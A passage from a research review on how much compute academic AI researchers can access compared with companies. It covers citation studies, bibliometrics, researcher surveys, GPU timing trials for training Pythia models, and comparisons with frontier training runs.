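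Chen and colleagues ranked each paper by citations against papers from the same year on the same topic. They used 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, to give each some time to collect citations, and controlled for conference, team size and number of institutions. Papers with ten times the capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8).

Adding capability to the model raised R², the share of the variation in citation rank that the model explains, by only 0.004. In this model, company papers' 85% lead in capability would correspond to a citation rank about one percentile point higher.

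The size of the link depends on how one measures citations:

| Measure of citations | Difference for ten times the capability |
|---|---|
| Rank within year and topic | 3.5 percentile points |
| Rank on a scale from OpenAlex, a database of publications | 1.3 percentile points, which could be chance |
| Expected number of citations | 61% more |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | 3.8 percentage points higher |

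The result is most dramatic for the expected number of citations, which depends heavily on the few papers that collect thousands. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,620 "Findings" papers, which the conferences publish outside their main programmes, and found a similar difference in rank, 4.6 percentile points.

Citations are also spread much more evenly than hardware. The top fifth of papers by hardware capability accounted for 84–90% of the hardware but received 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Papers in that fifth were more likely to be among the most-cited tenth (14.5%, compared with 9.1% of the rest), but most papers in the most-cited tenth used less powerful hardware.

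These results don't establish that more GPUs cause more citations, because the groups may also differ in their people and data. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and the visibility of their institutions, the difference in rank fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points in the papers with complete data. They could not adjust for talent or a company's ability to publicise its work. Causation can also run the other way, because groups with successful papers win grants and partnerships that pay for more GPUs.

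The small R² is equally weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. Capability is a crude measure of the compute a project used, and random error in it usually makes a link look weaker than it is. The papers were also all accepted at a selective conference, so projects that failed for lack of compute are missing. And comparing papers within a topic excludes one of the main ways compute could matter, by determining who can work on the topic at all.

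The two studies of citations disagree about which aspect of hardware matters most. Hao and colleagues found that citations per paper rose more clearly with an institution's TFLOP/s than with its number of GPUs. Chen and colleagues found that citations were linked more consistently to the number of GPUs than to newer chips. Papers that used ten times as many GPUs also had 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, although only 111 papers in the sample won one. Chen and colleagues' result is more reliable because they adjusted for year, conference and topic. Averages for whole institutions are also easily distorted by a few highly cited papers. In the foundation-model collection, the mean was 40 citations per paper and the median was only eight.

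### Research through a paid interface

Many papers now report no hardware because their authors didn't run the model themselves. They sent questions over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, which ran the model on its own chips and charged by the amount of text. The authors may not have known which chips were used, so a study of this kind appears to use no compute. Chen and colleagues treat such papers as missing data instead of recording a capability of zero. This keeps the papers from lowering the averages, but the compute they used still isn't counted.

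*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) extracted the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. Of the papers published since the start of 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. At the three main conferences, the shares were 57–63% for closed models and 69–72% for open-weight models, so at least a quarter of papers used both. Any GPUs listed in those papers may cover only part of the work.

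When a study uses a company's model, the hardware it reports can omit both the compute used for inference and the far larger amount used to train the model. Suppose a study processes ten million tokens with a model that has 40 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single A100 could do in a few hours at 30% utilization. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 million times as much. A university can easily afford the inference, but the study would be impossible if a company hadn't paid for the training.

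The hardware reported for work with open-weight models also excludes the compute used to pre-train them, but authors need suitable GPUs, their own or rented, to run them. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, more than the 80 GB of memory on the larger version of the A100. This may be why most authors choose smaller models; the median in these papers had 8 billion parameters.

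Paid interfaces seem to spread access. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly institutions use each kind of model. The index is 0 when all institutions use it equally and close to 1 when a single institution accounts for nearly all the use. For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, roughly the same as for small open-weight models. For open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters, it was still 0.90. A country's wealth was also less closely related to its use of closed models than to its use of open-weight ones, which fits the fact that an interface requires no investment in local hardware.

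This shift could distort the hardware trends. If groups with few GPUs switch to paid models and stop listing hardware, they drop out of the sample, and the median capability of the reported hardware rises even if no group has bought new chips. Chen and colleagues consider this a greater problem for their recent trends than for their citation results, which end in 2023.

Better reporting would reveal some of the hidden compute. Dong and colleagues propose that authors state the exact model version, the number of calls, the number of tokens and the approximate cost. Only 14% of mentions of closed models now identify the exact version. With the token count and the number of active parameters, a reader could estimate the inference compute as in the example above. But companies rarely disclose parameter counts, so the FLOP would remain uncertain for most closed models even if authors reported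 their usage in full.

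## Bibliometrics: topics, participation and openness

Papers that don't report their hardware still list author affiliations, and nearly all have an abstract. Bibliometric studies use these records to infer the effect of compute from who publishes, on what, and when. Such studies can cover hundreds of thousands of papers and go back to well before 2012.

### Before and after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed treat AlexNet's success in 2012 as a natural experiment. Few researchers had expected a neural network trained on GPUs to win ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and the result changed AI far more than the rest of computer science. Researchers can therefore use other fields of computer science to estimate what would have happened in AI without it.

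The study covers 171,394 papers from 2000 to 2019 at 57 leading conferences, ten in AI and 47 in fields such as software engineering and mobile computing. For each group of institutions, it predicts the number of papers at conference *i* in year *t* if the shock of 2012 had never happened:

*Y*(*i*, *t*) = *β* × size(*i*, *t*) + *α*(*i*) + *η*(*t*) + *λ*(*i*) × *f*(*t*)

Size is the total number of papers at the conference, *α* is the group's usual level there, and *η* is a change that affects all conferences in a year. The last term represents hidden trends *f*, which each conference follows to a different degree *λ*. Generalized synthetic control estimates the trends from the 47 other conferences, then uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how closely it follows them. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number, averaged over the AI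 conferences and the years from 2012.

| Group | Extra papers per AI conference per year | Same, with credit split among authors |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +47 | +26 |
| 46 large technology companies | +45 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (could be chance) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
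| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

The gains of companies and elite universities overlap heavily. Papers that companies wrote with universities rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers they wrote alone rose by 8. Companies also gained six times as many joint papers with the top 50 universities as with those ranked 301–500. This overlap is why splitting credit for joint papers roughly halves the gains at the top.

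The losses are relative to the predicted number of papers, which rises as a conference grows. For universities ranked 201–300, the prediction rises by about 13 papers for every 100 that a conference adds. These universities could have published 14 fewer papers than predicted and still have published more than before.

Ahmed and Wahed ran two placebo tests, one that moved the shock to 2009 and one that treated software engineering as AI. Neither produced an effect. When they used a different university ranking, the estimated gain for the top 50 universities halved to 19 papers, but the estimated loss for those ranked 201–300 barely changed. AI clearly changed after 2012, but these tests can't separate the effect of compute from that of companies' other advantages, such as staff and private data. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that companies may have moved effort into AI from the comparison fields,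 which would inflate the estimates for later years.

They also tried to link the change to compute more directly, using OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind the best-known models of each year. After 2012, an increase of one standard deviation in compute was associated with 29 more company papers per AI conference and 4 more from elite universities. This test is weak because it has only one compute figure for each year, and the 2019 figure is about 85% of the total for all 20 years. The test therefore mostly compares 2019 with earlier years, and anything else unusual about 2019 could explain the result equally well.

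### Company papers after 2020

Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson followed this up with a 2023 article in *Science*. Its main claim is that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, an announcement from MIT IDE, the MIT group where two of the three worked. The article reports that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Across 20 benchmarks, companies had the leading model, alone or with universities, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% since 2020.

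Its evidence on compute is more limited. In image classification, the average industry model of 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one, but parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute an image network uses.

Soon after 2020, the trend in papers reversed, at least for language models. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,979 preprints from January 2018 to September 2023. The combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% before 2023 to 13.0% in 2023, and Google's share nearly halved. The ratio of academic to industry papers rose from 2.3 before 2023 to 3.3 in 2023.

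Conference papers show a similar change. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks institutions by their language-model papers at 77 computer science conferences. Google came first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 Tsinghua and several other Asian universities had moved to the top. The total number of these papers grew from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024, so a company could fall in the ranking while publishing more papers than before. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with industry authors peaked between 2018 and 2021, which suggests that the relative decline extends beyond language models.

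Industry's share of papers fell while its share of notable models rose towards 90%. The two trends are compatible because most papers about language models don't involve training a large one. Movva and colleagues found that half of the first authors in 2023 had never co-authored a language-processing preprint. Many came from fields such as computer vision, software engineering and security, where they used existing models. Companies were also publishing less openly, though they still wrote a disproportionately large share of the most-cited papers. A rising academic share of papers is therefore poor evidence that academics have more compute.

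### Words as a measure of compute

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure compute use from the vocabulary of papers. They collected the abstracts of papers whose models took at least 10^19 FLOP to train, found the most common words, and selected those they associated with large-scale computing. They then searched for these words in about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, covering the 25 largest machine learning topics in the OpenAlex database.

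When the use of compute-related words in a topic's abstracts rose by 10%, the share of papers by academic-only teams fell by 1.73%. The fall was 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modelling. Over the period, these words became 17.8% more common in academic abstracts and 33.0% more common in industry abstracts.

The 42 terms are only weak evidence that academics withdrew from topics as those topics came to need more compute. Some of the terms are very general, such as "size", "days" and "engineering". "Memory" also appears in "long short-term memory", the name of a network design that long predates large clusters.

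Other terms on the list, including "computational", "expensive" and "costs", can indicate a shortage of compute. Ahmed and Wahed compared abstracts at AAAI, a leading AI conference, and found that lower-ranked universities were more concerned with computational cost and complexity. An abstract about saving memory on a cheap GPU counts as compute-related in the same way as one about a thousand-chip cluster.

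The source of the words also biases the comparison towards industry, because companies trained many of the models above 10^19 FLOP, and "GPT", "Megatron" and "GShard" are names of company systems. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list, but another list would share most of these problems.

Even at face value, the relationship is modest. A 33% rise in compute-related words would correspond to a fall of about 6% in the academic-only share, for example from 80% to 75%. Academia's share of the most compute-intensive notable models fell far more. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a commercially valuable topic such as machine translation may attract both companies and compute.

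### Working on models that companies release

Google released the language model BERT in 2018 with its weights free to download, which let researchers study a large model without pre-training one. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the NeurIPS papers of 2018–2022 for BERT and two close relatives, and counted those that modified or investigated the models, leaving out those that only used them as a comparison. The number more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. They interpret this as part of a turn by academics towards company models, but the count doesn't separate academic papers from company ones.

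The practice is now far more common. More than half of recent language-processing papers use an open-weight model, but this share isn't comparable with the 3% for BERT because it covers a different field and includes papers that only ran a model. Dong and colleagues found open-weight models in 22,883 papers. About two-thirds of these papers used a model from Meta, 38% used one from Alibaba, and many used several models.

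Similar data exist for science as a whole. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles and identified 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a large language model in their research. Papers that used only one model family show researchers' preferences most clearly, because their authors had to choose. Among these papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while the share using open-weight families reached 44.0%.

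Much of this growth came from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight use in single-family papers in 2026, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. After adjustment for other factors, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For non-Chinese open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Researchers have mostly switched from one company's model to another's, although they can now run and modify the new one themselves. Pre-training has not moved back to universities, and Dunivin concludes that researchers have not made a general turn to open science.

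### Who releases code

Openness also depends on whether researchers publish the code for their own models. Besiroglu and colleagues took 565 NeurIPS papers and found 94 that presented a new model, of which 69 had public code. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log odds of releasing code = *a* − 1.52 × (fraction of authors from industry) + terms for team size and year

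Going from no industry authors to all industry authors therefore multiplies the odds of releasing code by e^−1.52, or 0.22. Academic-only teams released code for 81.4% of their papers, which gives odds of 0.814/0.186, or about 4.4. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of 0.96 for all-industry teams, which is a probability of 0.96/1.96, or 49%.

Industry-only teams' rate of releasing code is about 32 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 40%. The paper's text describes these teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, which gives the percentage-point difference as if it were the relative one.

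The estimate is very uncertain. With a standard error of 0.72, the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about −2.9 to −0.1. If the academic rate is 81%, the rate for industry-only teams could be from 19% to 80%. The raw counts also suggest a smaller difference. A rate of 81.40% in this sample must mean 35 of 43 academic-only papers, which leaves 34 of the other 51, or 67%.

Code release also became much more common over time. The coefficient for 2021 is +2.13, larger than the industry effect and in the opposite direction. If academics now released code for 95% of their papers, the same industry effect would put industry-only teams at 81%, 14 points lower. A far larger comparison by Coakley and colleagues found no clear gap between the sectors in how well papers document their work. Some evidence suggests that companies share less code, but it is not enough to say how much less.

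Publishing code does not guarantee that others can repeat an experiment that relied on a closed model. Of the papers Dong and colleagues found using closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, a third used at least one that its provider had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, the providers had shut down every one of these models they used.

### Other reasons for the shift

Companies may have hired a growing share of AI researchers as well as taking the lead in compute. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including government laboratories. Industry's share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%, so academics published about 2.5 times as many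 papers per head as industry researchers in 2001 and about 4.5 times as many in 2019.

Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. Paper counts therefore understate how much talent has moved. Higher pay is an obvious reason to move. By 2021, the top 1% of earners made at least $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars.

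Hiring alone doesn't easily explain the pattern in universities. If companies recruit most heavily from elite universities, those universities should have lost the most ground, but they gained while lower-ranked ones fell behind. Hiring is also partly an effect of compute. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* argues that leading researchers go where they can run cutting-edge experiments. The two explanations therefore overlap when a professor leaves for a company to use its cluster.

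Funding pays for staff and data as well as chips. The *Science* article compares the $1.5 billion that US government agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021 with more than $340 billion of industry spending worldwide. This exaggerates the gap in research budgets, because it compares one government with a global total that is not limited to research. Counts of affiliations miss company money that reaches universities, which *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traces through funding acknowledgements.

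Academics may avoid large training runs because they are interested in other questions. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) compares the topics of preprints and reports that company research is less diverse than academic research. Companies specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and do less work on other methods, social and ethical questions, and applications in fields such as health. This difference in topics would produce a gap in training compute even if everyone had the same chips. But the choice of topic may depend on compute, since researchers tend to pick questions they can answer with the compute they have.

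In *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), US researchers who were asked what had stopped their projects named a lack of data or available researchers more often than a lack of compute. This is direct evidence that compute is not the only obstacle. The answers may still understate the effect of compute, because researchers who gave up on large models years ago no longer have such projects to abandon.

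## Surveys and timing trials: what university groups have and what they can train

Surveys can show what publication records rarely do: how many GPUs researchers can use, for how long, and which experiments they had to drop, if the right people answer. Most academics who answered surveys between 2021 and 2024 had only a handful of GPUs. Timing trials measure how long training takes on such hardware, and suggest that a well-equipped university group could train a language model with several billion parameters in one or two months. The largest company training run used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as such a group could get from one good machine in a month.

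Most of the survey evidence comes from three groups. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, surveyed natural language processing researchers in universities and companies. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States for its 2023 report *The Main Resource is the Human*. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed only academics and then ran the timing trials.

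| Survey | Date | Responses | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | July 2021 | 312, about a quarter from industry | Mass email to members of the field's professional association, and Twitter |
| CSET | Mostly June–July 2022 | 410 complete, 123 partial | Email to published authors and to company staff found through LinkedIn data |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | April 2024 | 50, from 35 institutions in several countries | Word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels |

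### A few GPUs for most, thousands for a few

In the 2021 survey, 229 people said how many GPUs they could use, and 62% of them had fewer than eight. Fifteen people (6.6%) had more than 100. Those 15 accounted for 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. They had about 640 each on average, compared with seven or eight for everyone else.

These figures measure access rather than ownership. Lee and colleagues asked each respondent how many GPUs were available to them, so two respondents who share a cluster may both have counted all of its GPUs.

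Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry as a whole had significantly more compute than academia, apart from a few extreme cases. However, their rank-based test found a difference among the five job groups (students, postdocs, academic group leaders, and researchers at small and large companies). Follow-up tests compared the groups' means in pairs, and no pair passed the strict threshold for significance. When one respondent has 3,000 GPUs and most have fewer than eight, means are so unstable that such tests can easily miss a large gap.

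Khandelwal and colleagues also asked how long people could use their GPUs. The typical academic could use four for days at a time. Some better-equipped academics had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common models were the A100, the cheaper A6000 and the RTX 3090, a gaming card. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, which were then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips.

Few groups could make up the shortfall by renting, because 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Price may be one reason. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price excludes electricity and staff, but these would have to add at least about $450,000 over five years before buying cost as much as renting.

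Even researchers with a good cluster on campus may have trouble using much of it. In the same survey, 41% said their cluster couldn't run a job across several machines, which limits a training run to the GPUs in one machine. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

Figures from Australia suggest why somebody with access to hundreds of GPUs can still wait days for four. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. If every user wanted four GPUs at once, fewer than one in ten could have them. Many of those users probably need no GPUs, so the real queues are shorter than this implies.

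### Is compute what holds researchers back?

Of the researchers Lee and colleagues surveyed, 57% had been unable to run experiments important to a project in the previous year because they lacked compute. About a third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results, and students had significantly more trouble with this than researchers at large companies. Reviewers had asked 30% of respondents for experiments they lacked the resources to run.

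Khandelwal and colleagues found that 66% of academics rated their access to GPUs at three or lower on a five-point scale. This is a milder complaint than it looks, because a three meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", which could describe almost any scientist.

In the CSET survey, by contrast, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. About half said they would hire people first if their budget doubled, and only about a fifth would buy compute first. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

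CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, a public collection of the questionnaire and analysis code, confirms that the report and the paper by Gelles and colleagues use the same survey. Their agreement is therefore not additional evidence for the result.

The talent result is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because a resource can be important without being scarce. Almost every project needs skilled people, even one that is desperately short of GPUs. The budget question is a better test because it is about what researchers would buy next. But twice an ordinary research budget still wouldn't pay for a large training run, so even a group that wants to do one might sensibly hire someone instead.

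People also adapt their plans to what they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". In the two years before the survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for that reason, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one. Similarly, in the survey by Lee and colleagues, researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but seemed to have the least difficulty running their experiments.

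Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours used for their most compute-intensive project of the past five years. Industry researchers had spent significantly more money on compute. They may have used faster chips, but much of the difference could also come from how costs are counted, because academics often use university clusters at no charge to their own project. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

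These findings are consistent with the enormous gap in the model databases. The survey describes AI researchers in general, most of whom would never train a frontier model. It had 120 complete responses from industry, and the few teams that train frontier models would barely affect the results even if some of them had answered. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough in future, and academics among the heaviest users were the most worried.

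### Who answered, and how long ago

All three surveys depended on volunteers. CSET compiled a list of about 31,000 people and received complete or partial responses from 1.7% of them. Researchers who are short of compute have more reason than others to answer a questionnaire about it, which would make shortages look more common than they are.

Selection can also work the other way. CSET drew its academics from people who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals from 2016 to 2021, so its list left out people who had failed to publish there because they lacked compute, as well as those who had left research. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had only 50 respondents, so its 85% figure would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way even if the sample had been random.

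Lee and colleagues say that their sample is not representative, and they received no responses from Africa. Tsado and Lee (2024) partly fill this gap in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, which analyses usage data for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for AI practitioners. About 1% had GPUs on their premises and another 4% could pay for cloud GPUs. The rest used ordinary laptops or Google's free Colab service.

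These are not mainly university researchers, and the two writers founded organisations that campaign for or depend on African AI talent. One of their figures also looks wrong. They say $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an old A100, which is roughly $17 an hour. Epoch AI's cost estimates put the faster H100 at about $2 an hour, though the writers' price may be for a machine with several GPUs. Even a large error in the 5% figure would still leave most of this group far worse off than the academics in the other surveys.

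The surveys are also old. The first two took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the third took place when few academics had used an H100. It is reassuring that Chen and colleagues found a median capability of four A100s in language-processing papers from 2025, since that is roughly what the typical academic had in 2024.

Newer surveys have not replaced the earlier ones. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *AI Researcher Needs Assessment Survey* closed in October 2025, but its results do not seem to be public. Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relies on the 2024 survey for data on academics' access to GPUs.

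Their article does contain newer spending data, which suggest that the gap between universities is growing. Among 57 American computing departments that grant doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. The spending covers salaries as well as hardware, so it can't be converted into a number of GPUs. But "four GPUs for days" may now be too low for a rich department and about right, or even generous, for a poor one.

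### Timing a run without finishing it

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long such hardware would take to repeat the training of well-known models. They tested five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and four other language and image models. They used four types of GPU, with one, two, four or eight in a single machine, and kept each model's original design and training settings.

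Training consists of many nearly identical steps. Pythia's original recipe has 143,000 of them, so if one step takes 11 seconds, the whole run takes about 18 days. Khandelwal and colleagues could therefore estimate the length of a full run by timing a few passes and updates and multiplying by the number of steps.

Each step of Pythia's training processes a batch of 1,024 text sequences and then updates the model's parameters once. However, few GPUs have enough memory to hold their share of the batch at once, so the program has to process it in pieces and add up the results. This gives the same update but takes several passes. For example, if each of four GPUs has room for 16 sequences, a step needs 1,024 / (4 × 16) = 16 passes.

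Khandelwal and colleagues first doubled the number of sequences per GPU until the memory was full. After a warm-up, they timed three forward and backward passes and three parameter updates. The estimated training time is then

*T* = *S* × (*N* × *p* + *u*)

where *S* is the number of steps, *N* is the number of passes per step, *p* is the time for one pass and *u* is the time for one update.

This method assumes that the machine runs at the same speed for weeks. It also uses random data prepared in advance, so the GPUs never wait for a disk. Real runs crash and slow down. Olmo 3's main run averaged about 80% of its reported speed, and a similar loss would turn a 32-day estimate into 40 days.

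### Why the chip's specifications mislead

A simpler estimate divides the model's total FLOP by the peak speed of the GPUs. For the Pythia models, this gave training times on average six times shorter than those Khandelwal and colleagues measured with standard, untuned software. The calculation assumes 100% utilization and leaves out the time the GPUs spend updating parameters.

The size of the error also varies between models, so an estimate from FLOP alone can rank their training times in the wrong order. On one A100, untuned training would take 232 days for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 160 days for the one with a billion, although the larger model needs more than twice as many operations.

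Some improvements have no drawback for the user beyond a little set-up. Khandelwal and colleagues compiled each model into GPU-optimised code and replaced standard components with faster hand-written versions, such as FlashAttention. They also set the GPU to drop some of the least significant digits when multiplying 32-bit numbers. Some models did not support all of these changes.

They then searched combinations of three ways to save memory:

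| Method | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation checkpointing | Discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when needed | Extra arithmetic |
| Sharding | Splits the weights and other training data structures among the GPUs instead of giving each a full copy | Communication between GPUs |
| Offloading | Moves some of these structures to the computer's main memory | Slow transfers to and from the GPU |

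Although each of these should slow training down, the right combination often sped it up on several GPUs, because the freed memory allowed larger batches and therefore fewer passes. This cut training time by as much as 71%. The best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median and 4.7 times as fast as the worst. With several GPUs there were up to 22 combinations to try, so it makes sense to search them automatically.

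The team tested nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 83 GPU-days, which is only slightly more than their estimate for a single Pythia-1B run on A100s. Tuning made training 4.3 times as fast on average. It also made some runs possible, because the two largest Pythia models did not fit on any of the machines without it.

| Model | 8 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
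| Pythia-160M | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Pythia-1B | 30 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Pythia-2.8B | 177 days | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,250 days | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

Memory matters more as models grow. Eight H100s have about 14 times the peak speed of eight RTX 3090s, but they would train Pythia-6.9B 39 times as fast. An RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on these H100s, so it depends much more on the slow memory-saving methods.

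In their best-known result, Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could train Pythia-1B in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, which is within reach of the better-equipped academics in their survey. Pythia's developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Across the models tested, eight A100s needed a third of the original GPU-days on average. Part of that reduction comes from newer chips, since some of the models, such as RoBERTa (2019), predate the A100.

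The 18-day estimate is probably too low. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that Pythia-1B takes 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which would take four A100s 17.6 days at full peak speed. The estimate therefore implies about 98% utilization, while large runs typically reach 30–50%. Training on a single machine avoids delays between machines, but some other delays remain. Either the FLOP count is too high or the measured steps were faster than a real run could sustain. At 50% utilization, the run would take about 35 days. The untuned time of 41 days implies 43% utilization, which is within the typical range.

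The estimate for Pythia-6.9B is more believable. Training it in 32 days on eight H100s would require about 59% utilization, which is high but possible for a well-tuned single machine. At 40%, it would take 47 days.

### A hundred thousand dollars or a hundred days

The title *$100K or 100 Days* refers to two ways of training Pythia-1B. A machine with four H100s, which cost about $130,000 at September 2024 prices, would take 8 days. A $4,000 desktop with two second-hand RTX 3090s would take 108 days.

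Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out the cost of a single run by spreading the price of the machine over five years. The last column below gives the cost of a run on each machine by their method, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Machine | Price | Time for Pythia-1B | Hardware cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 108 days | $200 |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 days | $300 |
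| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 days | $500 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 days | $800 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 days | $600 |
| 8 A100s | $160,000 | 9 days | $800 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 days | $500 |

The H100 was a better buy than the A100 despite its higher price. Two H100s would finish slightly sooner than four A100s and cost $25,000 less. The gaming cards are cheapest per run, but the comparison leaves out electricity, which would add more to the cost of a machine that has to run for over three months. The comparison also assumes every machine stays busy for five years.

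The expensive machines mainly save time. The median project in the author survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, so a 108-day run would take up nearly all of it and leave no time to repeat the run if something went wrong. Useful research also tends to need more than one run. To compare two designs fairly, a group might train each of them three times. At 18 days per run on four A100s, those six runs would also take 108 days.

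Khandelwal and colleagues want academics to do this kind of controlled comparison. Their example is CLIP, an influential 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its training objective, but careful experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think smaller groups could find such errors sooner if they knew what resources pre-training really requires.

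Newer small models are harder to replicate because developers now train them on far more data. OLMo-1B, an Ai2 model from 2024, is about the size of Pythia-1B but was trained on ten times as many tokens. At the speeds measured in these trials, training it would take about 180 days on four A100s, or 40 days on eight H100s.

### Eight H100s for a month

A machine with eight H100s is a generous budget for a university project. At 40% utilization, in 30 days it would perform

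8 × 30 × 86,400 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP

By the 6*ND* shortcut, this is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or one with seven billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. The same machine would need very different lengths of time to match the compute of some well-known training runs:

| Training run | Estimated compute | Time on eight H100s |
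|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | Under 3 minutes |
| The larger Transformer of 2017 | 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP | 49 minutes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 years |
| Olmo 3, main pre-training phase (2025) | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 210 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 9,400 years |

These times ignore memory limits, and the larger models would not fit on the machine. The record estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is about 115,000 times this monthly budget. A developer would need around 920,000 H100s to do that much computation in 30 days at the same utilization. Even perfect utilization of the machine would only reduce the ratio to 46,000. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were ten times too high, the ratio would still be more than 11,000.

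Most academics in the 2024 survey had much less than this. Four A100s running for a week at the same 40% utilization provide about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, one three-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s. That desktop would need about a month to match a week on four A100s.

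## Cluster inventories and the largest models trained on public machines

Researchers can also apply for time on government-funded supercomputers, some of which have thousands of GPUs. Europe's largest public machine has about one-sixtieth of the computing power of the largest company site. In 2025, the largest well-documented training run on a public machine used about one-eightieth of the compute of the largest company run. Most projects on public machines get far less compute than that.

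### An inventory of 500 supercomputers

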